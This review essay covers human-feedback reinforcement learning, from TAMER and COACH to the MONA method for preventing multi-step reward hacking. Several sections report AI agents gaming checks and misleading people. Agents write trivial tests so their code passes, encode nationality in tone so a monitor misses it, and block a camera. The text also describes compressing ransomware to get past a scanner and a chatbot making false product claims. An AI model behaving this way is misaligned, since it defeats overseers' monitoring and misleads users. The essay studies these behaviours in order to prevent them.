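By the end, the successful methods drove better than the TAMER agents whose feedback models they used, including the best trainer's agent. They also improved Sarsa's final performance as well as its learning speed. After 1,000 attempts, Sarsa alone still took about 99 or 103 steps to reach the top, depending on its starting estimates. Nearly all the methods with better final results than Sarsa had already beaten that after 500 attempts.

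In action biasing, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w R̂_H(s, a)

where w is a weight that shrinks by 2% after each attempt. Suppose the agent has learned that pushing left is worth −100 and pushing right −95, but the trainer's model predicts +1 for left and 0 for right. With w at 10, left scores −90 and wins. After 35 attempts w has fallen below 5, so the agent switches to right. The trainer decides what it tries first, and the task's reward decides what it keeps. By the 500th attempt, the weight is less than a ten-thousandth of its original size.

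Reward shaping is riskier because it changes the agent's objective. If w is 1 and the model predicts +1 for a step, that predicted approval cancels the step's penalty, and the agent has no incentive to finish quickly. Action biasing leaves the reward unchanged, so the agent still learns values for the real task.

The failure of the sixth method in the table bears on what trainers mean by their feedback. The method scores each state by the highest feedback predicted for any action there, and rewards the agent for moving to a state with a higher score. If trainers sent literal action values, these scores would rise towards the goal, as they do in the corridor (0.81, 0.9 and 1), and the rewards would guide the agent there. If trainers just approve of the right move wherever the agent is, every state gets about the same score and the rewards provide no such guidance. The method's weak effect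 fits the second account better. Knox and Stone likewise suggest that feedback compares the actions within a state and carries little information about how good the state is. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use comparisons between states.

The starting estimates also mattered. Sarsa alone did best when it started with the optimistic estimate that every action was worth 0. An agent that starts this way lowers its estimate for each action it tries, so steering it towards good actions made them look worse than the bad actions it hadn't tried. With a pessimistic start of about −120, good actions looked better once the agent had tried them, and almost every combination worked better.

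### Letting the trainer step in

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four successful methods and added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Action biasing and control sharing again did best in both tasks, and they worked across a wide range of weights. Q augmentation came next. Reward shaping, the method researchers most often suggest, made no significant difference in cart pole even at its best weight. Knox and Stone concluded that feedback should influence which actions the agent takes without changing its value estimates.

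They also let a trainer step in while the agent was already learning from the task's reward. The agent keeps a record of the situations in which it has recently received training. The feedback model strongly influences the agent in similar situations and has little influence elsewhere, and its influence fades everywhere when the trainer is absent. Simply reducing that influence over time wouldn't work, because the trainer may arrive late or return.

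One of the researchers did all the training, with three runs per condition, so the results are only suggestive. Both methods beat Sarsa in both tasks. Even in the least convincing case, control sharing in cart pole with training from the 25th attempt, the agent earned almost twice Sarsa's reward. Training from the first attempt brought the most reward overall. But in three of four comparisons, agents that had already learned something on their own made better use of a trainer than new agents did, and in the fourth both made about equally good use of one.

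### What recent systems learn from people

The newer real-time systems don't rely on feedback alone. *GUIDE* trains an agent with γ = 0.99 on the sum of a person's ratings and the task's reward. This is reward shaping with a far-sighted agent, a combination that earlier results give reason to be wary of. Its two harder tasks are finding a treasure in a maze and catching a fleeing opponent. Both give +10 for success and −1 for every step, while ratings run from −1 to 1. If the agent adds the ratings without scaling them, even the highest rating only cancels the penalty for a step. No loop can then have a positive total reward, so the positive circuits that trapped the maze robots can't form.

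The 50 trainers had no experience with the tasks and gave feedback for 10 minutes by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale. A model of their feedback then replaced them for another 10 minutes. In the harder tasks, *GUIDE* agents succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than agents with only the task's reward, and reached the same level in half the time. They were up to 50 points ahead of a modernised Deep TAMER that used only feedback. These figures suggest that feedback alone did worse than the task's reward alone, though both are maximums and may come from different tasks. The comparison can't show how much of *GUIDE*'s lead over Deep TAMER came from adding the task's reward, because Deep TAMER both lacked that reward and was myopic.

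Much of the benefit seems to have come from better exploration. In the treasure task, agents with a trainer were already searching the maze more efficiently after two minutes of feedback. Agents without a trainer eventually explored just as fast.

*Pref-GUIDE* starts from the same agents and recorded feedback as *GUIDE*, but changes how training continues after the person leaves. It compares only ratings given within the same five seconds, and treats two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. With the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, it beat *GUIDE* in all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse than *GUIDE* in the treasure task, because some people's feedback was too poor to build a useful model from that person alone.

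A second version of *Pref-GUIDE* trains a separate model for each person and has all 50 models vote on which of two behaviours is better. This version did best in every task, and it did about equally well whether it trained agents for the top 15 people or for everyone. In the two harder tasks, it also beat a reward based on distance and the area explored, which experts had designed to guide the agent at every step. *GUIDE* had treated that reward as an upper bound on what human feedback could achieve.

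Voting removes mistakes that only one person makes, but not those that most people share. Every agent had also first learned from both feedback and the task's reward, so the result doesn't show what feedback can do by itself.

In *RLAnything* (2026), an agent that operates a computer learned from step-by-step judgements alone and did better than one that learned from scripts checking whether the task had succeeded. Each judgement covered both the current action and its influence on what came later. However, the judgements came from a reward model that the same system had already optimised. The model could rate every step, whereas any trainer in the Tetris or *Bowling* experiments would have got bored doing so.

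## How do approval-directed agents and MONA use the same kind of signal?

A TAMER agent can't learn a strategy that its trainer doesn't recognise as good. This limits its performance, but some AI safety researchers want agents to have this restriction. They worry that a very capable agent could find ways of earning reward that its designers didn't intend and can't detect. An agent that learns only plans a person can follow and approve of would have fewer chances to do this.

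### The approval-directed agent

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*. For each available action, it estimates how highly a person, called the overseer, would rate that action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the rule is to pick the action a that maximises

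V(a) = how good the overseer would judge a to be, on reflection

V here is the rating of an action, not the state value used elsewhere. The foresight comes from this rating, because the overseer should rate an action higher if she expects it to have better consequences than another. The agent does not add up later ratings. TAMER chooses actions in almost the same way, except that its model predicts the signal a trainer would send within moments, not the rating she would give after long thought.

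The usual alternative is a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever actions best achieve a goal. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may be worse. But the overseer's job is easier, because she needs to know only what the agent knows to rate an action, whereas she would have to anticipate everything a powerful agent might do to reach a goal before she could specify a safe one. She may still know less than the agent does. If the agent knows which of two boxes contains a diamond and she doesn't, she can't reward the right choice.

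The size of the trainer's signals hardly mattered in the corridor as long as they ranked the moves correctly, but it matters a great deal when the agent is unsure how the overseer would rate an action. Christiano's example is an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If she always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. Suppose instead that she would rate a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100 (the numbers are invented). Crossing now has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so the agent takes the detour. "Right" and "wrong" labels can teach a robot to get through a maze, but this agent needs ratings that reflect how much is at stake, as action values do.

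### MONA's objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action that maximises

r(s, a) + γV(s′)

and learns V from the rewards it later receives. A MONA agent maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

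Here r^I is the immediate reward for the step, and r^A is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the step improves the agent's future prospects. This approval is a foresight-based step reward because she forecasts the step's usefulness instead of waiting to see what happens next. The two formulas have the same structure, but in MONA the overseer supplies the second term.

Suppose the overseer's approval in the corridor is the discounted value of the cell where the agent lands. In cell 2, both moves earn an immediate reward of 0, but moving right earns approval of 0.9 and moving left earns 0.729. Reward plus approval therefore equals the optimal action value from the earlier table, so an agent that considers only one step still takes the shortest route. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent acts optimally in general when approval equals the value of the next state under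 an optimal policy.

They also prove a result for less capable overseers. If approval reflects the value of the next state under some other policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that policy from every state. It can do much better, as in the corridor, where moving right has a positive advantage in every cell even for an agent that moves at random. An overseer who could predict only how a random walker would do from the next cell would therefore still teach the shortest route, while an agent that imitated the random walker would move at random.

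| Method | What the agent maximises at each step | Where the foresight comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r + γV(s′) | rewards received later |
| TAMER | R̂_H(s, a) | the trainer, by assumption |
| Approval-directed agent | the rating the overseer would give on reflection | the overseer |
| MONA | r^I + r^A | the overseer |

A TAMER trainer's feedback has to cover both the present step and the future, whereas MONA can use a programmed reward for the present step. But designers don't have to separate the two parts, and Farquhar and colleagues used a single score for each step in their experiments with language models. In that form, MONA has the same objective as TAMER. The agent maximises one number per step, with γ = 0, and relies on whatever produces the number to have considered the future.

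### The same update as COACH

To train neural networks with MONA, Farquhar and colleagues split each attempt into one-step pieces, added the approval to each piece's reward, and applied a standard policy-gradient method. When an attempt lasts only one step, the return for an action is just its reward, so the basic update is

Δθ = α (r^I + r^A) ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

COACH without a trace makes the same update, with the trainer's feedback, f, in place of r^I + r^A. If the overseer accurately forecasts how well the agent will do under its current policy, MONA's reward is the action value, so COACH's convergence proof applies. The proof doesn't apply if she forecasts how she would finish the task herself, but the agent is still guaranteed to do at least as well as her policy.

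COACH and MONA are more alike in their mathematics than in their training. A COACH trainer changes her signals as she watches the agent improve, while the approval in MONA's experiments came from fixed models and formulas. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a second language model to estimate values, so their updates were more complicated than the one above.

### Hacks that take more than one step

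MONA differs from TAMER and COACH mainly in its purpose, which is to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step when at least two of the steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the total reward. MONA targets plans in which an early step sets up a later reward, so it does not prevent single-step hacking, such as a chatbot flattering a user in one reply.

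One example is an agent that learns to make money by using a computer and discovers that emailing ransomware is profitable. Its developers scan outgoing code and penalise the agent when the scanner finds something malicious. An ordinary agent may then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because compression leads to profit later. A MONA agent gets no credit for that later profit. Its reward for compressing the code depends only on how valuable the overseer thinks that step is, and she has no reason to prefer compressed code. The method therefore works even if she has never thought of compression as a way to evade the scanner.

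Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precisely with a diagram in which arrows run from each action to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to a reward that counts for that action. For an ordinary agent, this includes every later state and reward, but for a MONA agent it includes only the state the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

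The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step. Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a step that earns high reward by itself may happen to set up a hack, and a language model may have had a tendency to hack before MONA training began.

The argument also requires that approval not depend on what happens after the action. Otherwise, the later outcome would still influence the agent through the overseer's approval. The overseer can consult a model of human ratings, or even commission a research project, but she shouldn't use the observed outcome. Deep TAMER's bowling trainers would have broken this rule because they waited to see how many pins fell.

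### Writing tests and judging loans

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. The ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards for each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected what the agent learned to do in the first.

In the programming task, the agent wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The agent had already had so much training on similar problems that it would not otherwise have improved, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions.

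After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and the agent's program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less of the measured reward, but their programs did better on high-quality tests the agents had never seen.

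This is good evidence that looking ahead caused the hack, but weaker evidence for the value of the overseer's foresight, because ten copies of a correct test could score as well as ten varied ones. The approval gave the MONA agent no reason to start writing varied tests, but the agent also had no reason to stop, since making the second step easier earned it no reward in the first.

In the loan task, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A second model penalised any summary that referred to nationality. The researchers invented the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted the rewarded decision only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality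 could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Ordinary agents scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. Given a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, one agent described the finances favourably if the applicant was Welsh but warned about the lack of disposable income if they were English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect their scores.

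The monitor's approval mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed it covertly through tone. The researchers suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training. As with the programming task, the result mainly supports the myopic half of MONA.

### A camera and a noisy overseer

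The last environment tests the approval more directly. An agent on a grid of 16 cells has to push a box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the attempt ends when it detects a box going in, so an agent that behaves as intended scores once. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view, then push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

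Farquhar and colleagues computed ideal approval from the values of a policy that already did the task as intended. They added random errors of various sizes to imitate an imperfect overseer, and varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. Unlike a discount factor, this planning horizon is a hard limit, so rewards beyond it have no effect.

With accurate approval, an agent that planned only one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, it still performed well without hacking at some planning horizons. When blocking the camera was harder, the agent could safely plan further ahead.

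Agents without approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. Approval therefore made the agents competent, while the short horizon kept them from hacking. The researchers also started one set of agents with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained them out of it, so it must do more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

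These results are encouraging for cases where overseers make random mistakes, but they don't show what happens when the mistakes are consistent, such as a preference for steps that look like progress. No person gave approval in any of the three environments, so the experiments test how an agent uses a forecast, but not whether people can provide one.

### When approval depends on the outcome

An overseer might try to make approval accurate by seeing what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model, one that didn't change during training, make the loan decision from each summary. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it could still influence the frozen model.

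When the approval for a step included the payoff from the next one, the agent returned to the hack of encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions then depended on nationality. This happened even though the agent considered only one step. The task and the optimisation were the same as before, so the result strongly supports the rule against using outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, listed here from the safest to the least safe.

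| How the overseer sets approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help her finish the task herself | Rejects steps she couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Misses good steps whose value she can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
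| Finishes the task herself in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real result | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the method in the second row to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out. They left a systematic comparison of all six methods to future work. The second-row method is also the closest to what TAMER's designers assumed trainers do. The frozen-model experiment resembles the method in the fourth row.

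### What MONA gives up

The drawback of this approach is that the agent misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", because no human overseer would have approved it in advance.

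In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy with a high score may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for systems whose behaviour people can no longer evaluate reliably. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient.

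None of the MONA experiments measures this loss in performance. MONA earned less reward than ordinary training in the loan task, but the difference came from the reward for using nationality. Measuring the loss would require a task with a legitimate strategy that works well but that the overseer fails to appreciate.

### Did the earlier studies find foresight?

Farquhar and colleagues cite the older research in a single sentence. They say it found that "human feedback often contains foresight" (citing MacGlashan and colleagues). They add that feedback can be modelled as an advantage function (citing the work on mistaking advantage for reward) and that agents can optimise it myopically (citing Knox and Stone).

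The first claim goes further than the evidence. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that feedback depends on how the agent has behaved before, but they didn't measure whether people were forecasting anything.

Human feedback can be modelled as an advantage, but the work supporting this is about people's choices between clips of behaviour, not their ratings of single steps.

The claim about myopic learning is also accurate, but Knox and Stone attributed their results to positive circuits, not to foresight in the feedback. They wrote that more analysis was needed to conclude that γ = 0 was ideal.

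MONA's argument about incentives doesn't depend on any of these findings. An overseer who gives poor forecasts still removes the agent's incentive to set up a later reward, as long as she doesn't base her feedback on outcomes. Her foresight affects whether the agent learns to do anything useful. A developer can also explicitly ask an overseer for a forecast, while trainers in the earlier studies generally weren't asked for one.

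### Replacing the perfect overseer

Later researchers have taken up MONA, though the new evidence is still limited. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists it among methods for preventing deception by AI agents. The survey also attributes hacking in long tasks partly to rewarding only the final result, which leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. MONA's experiments suggest that rewarding the steps is not enough alone, because the ordinary agents received the same step rewards as the MONA agents and still hacked.

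Heath (2026) re-examined the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary agents hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. MONA agents with perfect approval never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm that the published data support the original result, but they don't come from a new full-length training run.

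In experiments, Heath replaced perfect approval with two simple learned models. One predicted the probability that a step would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. This makes the overseer more realistic because her judgement is imperfect. However, the second model needs examples labelled as hacking, which is unrealistic because MONA is supposed to work even when nobody can recognise a hack.

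Heath also tried planning four steps ahead, with an objective that sums the approval for each step. If approval already includes future value, summing it counts the same reward more than once, as in the positive circuits problem. Farquhar and colleagues' formula for longer horizons avoids this by adding approval only once, at the end.

In Heath's best run with learned approval, which used a one-step horizon, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may be due to too little training rather than a good overseer.

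## Do findings from early trainers carry over to overseers of long tasks?

Farquhar and colleagues describe the early research on human trainers as complementary to MONA. People in those studies taught robots to cross mazes and taught virtual dogs to stay out of gardens, whereas an overseer today might have to judge one step of a week-long software project.

### What the early experiments have in their favour

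People who knew nothing about how the learner worked could judge single steps well enough to teach a 19-move route through a maze to a myopic robot, which considers only immediate feedback. Knox and Stone had other robots add up people's approval over a long horizon in the same maze. Many of these robots went in circles and never reached the water, which was their goal. The myopic robots' trainers had also given feedback that rewarded going in circles, so the difference in results came mainly from how the robots used the feedback.

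This circling also fits Farquhar and colleagues' definition of multi-step reward hacking. Stepping back earns little praise by itself, but it lets the robot step forward and collect the same praise again, so the robot gains from the loop only by doing both. The maze experiments therefore produced a small version of the problem MONA addresses about a decade earlier, with real people giving the approval. MONA's experiments used models and formulas for this, so they lack the evidence from real people that the older work provides.

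### What a maze leaves out

The maze trainers could see the whole maze and had already steered the robot through it three times, so they had little to forecast and did not depend on the robot for information. The robot could not mislead them, and when it went wrong, they could see it circling. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for hacks that an overseer can't detect, and none of the early learners could have searched for such a hack. The early experiments therefore can't show whether step-by-step approval still works when an agent can gain approval by deceiving the person who gives it.

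Trainers also saw the agent respond within moments of a key press, and they adjusted their feedback accordingly. A chatbot trains on a reward model's scores, so the people whose judgements shaped that model can't withdraw their approval when the chatbot starts to misbehave. The closest early parallel is the Mountain Car test with fixed models of human feedback. Short horizons still worked better there, which suggests that their advantage does not depend on a live trainer. However, the people whose feedback was modelled had been training a myopic agent.

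The samples were small. Knox and Stone recruited ten trainers per discount factor for the first maze experiment and 25 for the second. They then excluded repeat participants, incomplete records and the least attentive trainers, who gave fewer than two signals per 100 steps. This left 42 and 107 people. The myopic robots faced identical conditions in both experiments, yet their success rates differed (p = 0.29), which Knox and Stone attribute to chance or to a less able group of recruits. They also warn that a different interface, algorithm or task, or different instructions, might produce qualitatively different results.

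### From 19 moves to a working week

The evaluation organisation METR measures agents by their *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than a person. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

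METR's researchers updated the measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

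The shortest route through the maze took about 15 seconds, and a 40-hour week is more than 9,000 times as long. A longer task need not be harder for a myopic agent, which considers only the next step, but it is much harder to oversee. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried. An overseer would need that history to judge a single fix, whereas a maze trainer needed to know only where the robot was. The overseer would also need more time. Deep TAMER's trainers gave about 1,000 signals in a 15-minute *Bowling* session. At two minutes each, 1,000 judgements would take about 33 hours.

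A developer could use another model as the overseer, as Farquhar and colleagues did, but models still have trouble with some kinds of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Judging a step in a coding task may well be easier, but developers can often check code automatically. They need forecasts more when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, which is also when forecasts are hardest to make.

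Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. One turn of a conversation or one web request is a natural starting point. The researchers don't know how short the steps would have to be for a system far more capable than people. Shorter steps also require more judgements, and the value of each step may depend more on what the agent does next.

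### Does the safety come from myopia or from the approval?

Farquhar and colleagues cite critics of myopic optimisation, including the researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned its value in 2020. One objection is that it demands more of the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. An ordinary learner can go unrewarded until a reply shows that the email worked, then credit the email for the reward. A myopic agent's overseer has to judge the email when it is sent. She has to understand why a strategy will work before the agent can learn it, so she may need to be more capable than the agent.

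Another part of the case is that myopic training may not change what the agent learns to do. If M(s, a) is the overseer's approval of an action, a far-sighted agent will make the same choices as the myopic one if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the last term is the discounted value of the highest approval available in the next state. In the three-cell corridor, suppose the overseer's approval is +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left, with γ = 0.9. A step right from cell 1 or 2 then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the step into the goal earns 1, and every step left earns −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. Any loop includes a step left and so loses more than it gains, and the far-sighted agent walks to the goal.

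The same conversion would have removed the loops that trapped the maze robots. But it requires knowing the approval for every action in the next state, which is difficult when the agent has many possible actions. It also makes the agent work out which steps deserve credit, although the overseer has already done so.

If approval reflects distant consequences, an agent may also have to reason about those consequences to predict the approval. Defenders of myopic training accept this. Myopic training does not guarantee that an agent will never make long-term plans.

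Critics add that forecasting could expose the overseer to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and she rates each paragraph by how much it will help the book sell. To rate the opening, she tries to predict what will follow. If the agent plans to include propaganda, she may predict that too, be swayed by it, and rate the opening more highly. She would be safe if she couldn't foresee the later paragraphs in such detail, but then she couldn't reward plans that depend on details, such as making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it.

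This dilemma seems too strict, because people often judge by habit and rules of thumb. An editor can recognise a good opening without imagining the whole book. Similarly, the early trainers could approve of a move along a known route without working out its consequences.

The main defence of myopic training is that it is less vulnerable to small mistakes. A small error in an ordinary reward can make a disastrous strategy score highest. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person watching would not have approved of the turns that kept it circling. More generally, the overseer would have to approve of many steps in a dangerous plan, so a few small errors are less likely to produce one. Defenders have cited COACH as evidence that people are better at giving approval than at designing rewards. Critics answer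 that COACH's trainers already knew what they wanted the robot to do, while the argument is about agents that find strategies nobody has thought of.

Some defenders also expect help from other AI systems to make the overseer more capable than the agent, but this depends largely on how well that help works. Another suggestion is to let her watch the whole attempt before she rates each step. This makes her job easier but restores the agent's incentive to set up a misleading result, as Farquhar and colleagues later found when they based approval on a frozen model's decisions.

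The equivalence argument compares myopic training on approval with far-sighted training on a reward carefully converted from that approval. In MONA's programming and loan tasks, however, both agents received the same unconverted step rewards, and only the far-sighted one learned the hack. Myopia therefore provides some safety when developers use the signals they actually have. The equivalence argument also assumes that the agent can't influence its own training. A far-sighted agent that finds a way to raise its future feedback has much more reason than a myopic one to seek out that opportunity again.

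However, only the quality of the approval protects against single-step hacks. In the programming task, for example, the agent could have written a program that recognised each expected test and returned the stored answer.

### When people's forecasts reward false answers

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a reason to worry about forward-looking feedback. When someone rates a chatbot's advice before acting on it, her rating depends partly on how well she expects things to turn out, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making her too optimistic. They propose simulating what happens next and showing her the result before she rates the conversation.

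They tested this mainly in a simulated shop. A customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see a table of every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

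The training feedback came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. When a smaller Llama model was trained on feedback given before the outcome, its satisfaction ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two of three products had 8K resolution when none did. A model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

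Two hundred people then used the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Everyone rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
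| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The training feedback did not come from people, but the first row shows what would have happened if these people had supplied it. They rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the more honest one, so training on their immediate ratings would not have pushed the misleading chatbot to change. Among people who used the misleading chatbot, the first rating had no significant relationship with true utility (p = 0.47).

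This problem differs from the ones in the maze, where trainers could see the robot's position for themselves. These customers relied on the chatbot for the facts behind their forecasts. Liang and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were, not what they expected to happen, but customers explicitly asked for a forecast still would not have known the television's real resolution.

### Foresight or hindsight?

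Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues address a single-step hack, which MONA does not claim to prevent. They worry instead that hindsight brings back multi-step hacking, as it did in the frozen-model experiment. For future systems that surpass people, they consider it safer to base approval on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as tools that help people evaluate difficult work.

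Both results can be right, because the outcomes in the two experiments differed. In the chatbot experiment, the rater learned a television's resolution, which the customer wanted to know and the chatbot could not change. In the loan task, the outcome measure was faulty because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. Hindsight replaces a forecast that the agent may have distorted with a measured result, so it helps only if that result is a good guide to what people want. For example, an overseer who saw only an agent's profits would approve of the steps that led to a profitable ransomware attack.

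The distinction between the two kinds of hack is also less clear than the reply suggests. Farquhar and colleagues looked more closely at the loan task and found that the ordinary agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination between its two steps. Later in training, it learned a better one that did need coordination.

If the overseer in the shop had been able to see the chatbot's table of features, she could have marked the 8K claim as false before anyone bought anything, without breaking MONA's rule against using outcomes. Neither paper tests this remedy, and it works only when someone can check the facts independently. Letting the agent argue for its own step is a poor substitute, because a false statement can be persuasive, as it was in the shop. Farquhar and colleagues allow it but say that it can make single-step hacking more likely.

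For short pieces of advice whose results are easy to verify, the evidence favors hindsight. For long tasks with an imperfect measure of success, the frozen-model result is a strong reason to keep outcomes from influencing approval and to give the overseer better information about the present step. Hindsight may also be impractical for long tasks, because Liang and colleagues say that tasks with many stages may need simulations that adapt as events unfold, which they leave to future work.

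### Designing an overseer's feedback

An overseer should judge how much a step improves the agent's prospects, not how well the task is going overall. If the agent adds up ratings of overall progress, it counts the same future success many times, but it can safely add up the exact advantages of an optimal policy. The regret training that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried suggests that people can learn to judge in roughly this way. That training covered only choices between clips, so we can only infer that overseers could rate single steps of a long task like this. The overseer should probably compare each step with the best one available, because if she compares it with what the agent usually does, her old ratings go out of date as the agent improves.

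An overseer also needs to know what a rating of zero means. Knox and Stone did not tell the maze trainers that the keys stood for 1 and −1, because they wanted the experiment to resemble everyday use. Knox and colleagues set the zero point in simulations by adjusting the scores afterwards. Nobody in these studies tested the equivalent instruction for people, to give zero to the best available step and less to the others. An overseer who can't identify the best step couldn't follow it. Knox and Stone also suggest starting the agent's estimates near the average reward, so that ordinary praise doesn't make familiar places look better than unexplored ones, but they did not test this either.

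Separating guidance from evaluation has more direct support. The kitchen agent learned much faster when Thomaz gave its trainers a separate way to suggest the next action, though partly because the suggestions gave it extra information. A similar setup for a language-model agent would include a comment box where overseers could suggest what to try next without affecting the score for the last step. This seems a safe extension of the kitchen result, although that experiment involved only 28 people.

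It may also help to show the overseer how the agent currently behaves. In the virtual-dog experiment, people praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how people's picture of an agent differs from its policy. Knox and Stone mention a 2013 study by Li and colleagues in which trainers saw either the agent's confidence in its actions or a summary of its past performance. This changed how much feedback they gave and how well the agent learned. Applying this to MONA carries some risk, because an overseer who sees which past attempts scored well may start to approve of whatever preceded a high score, including the first half of a hack she hasn't recognised. A description of what the agent tends to do would be safer than a record of its scores, but this is an untested inference.

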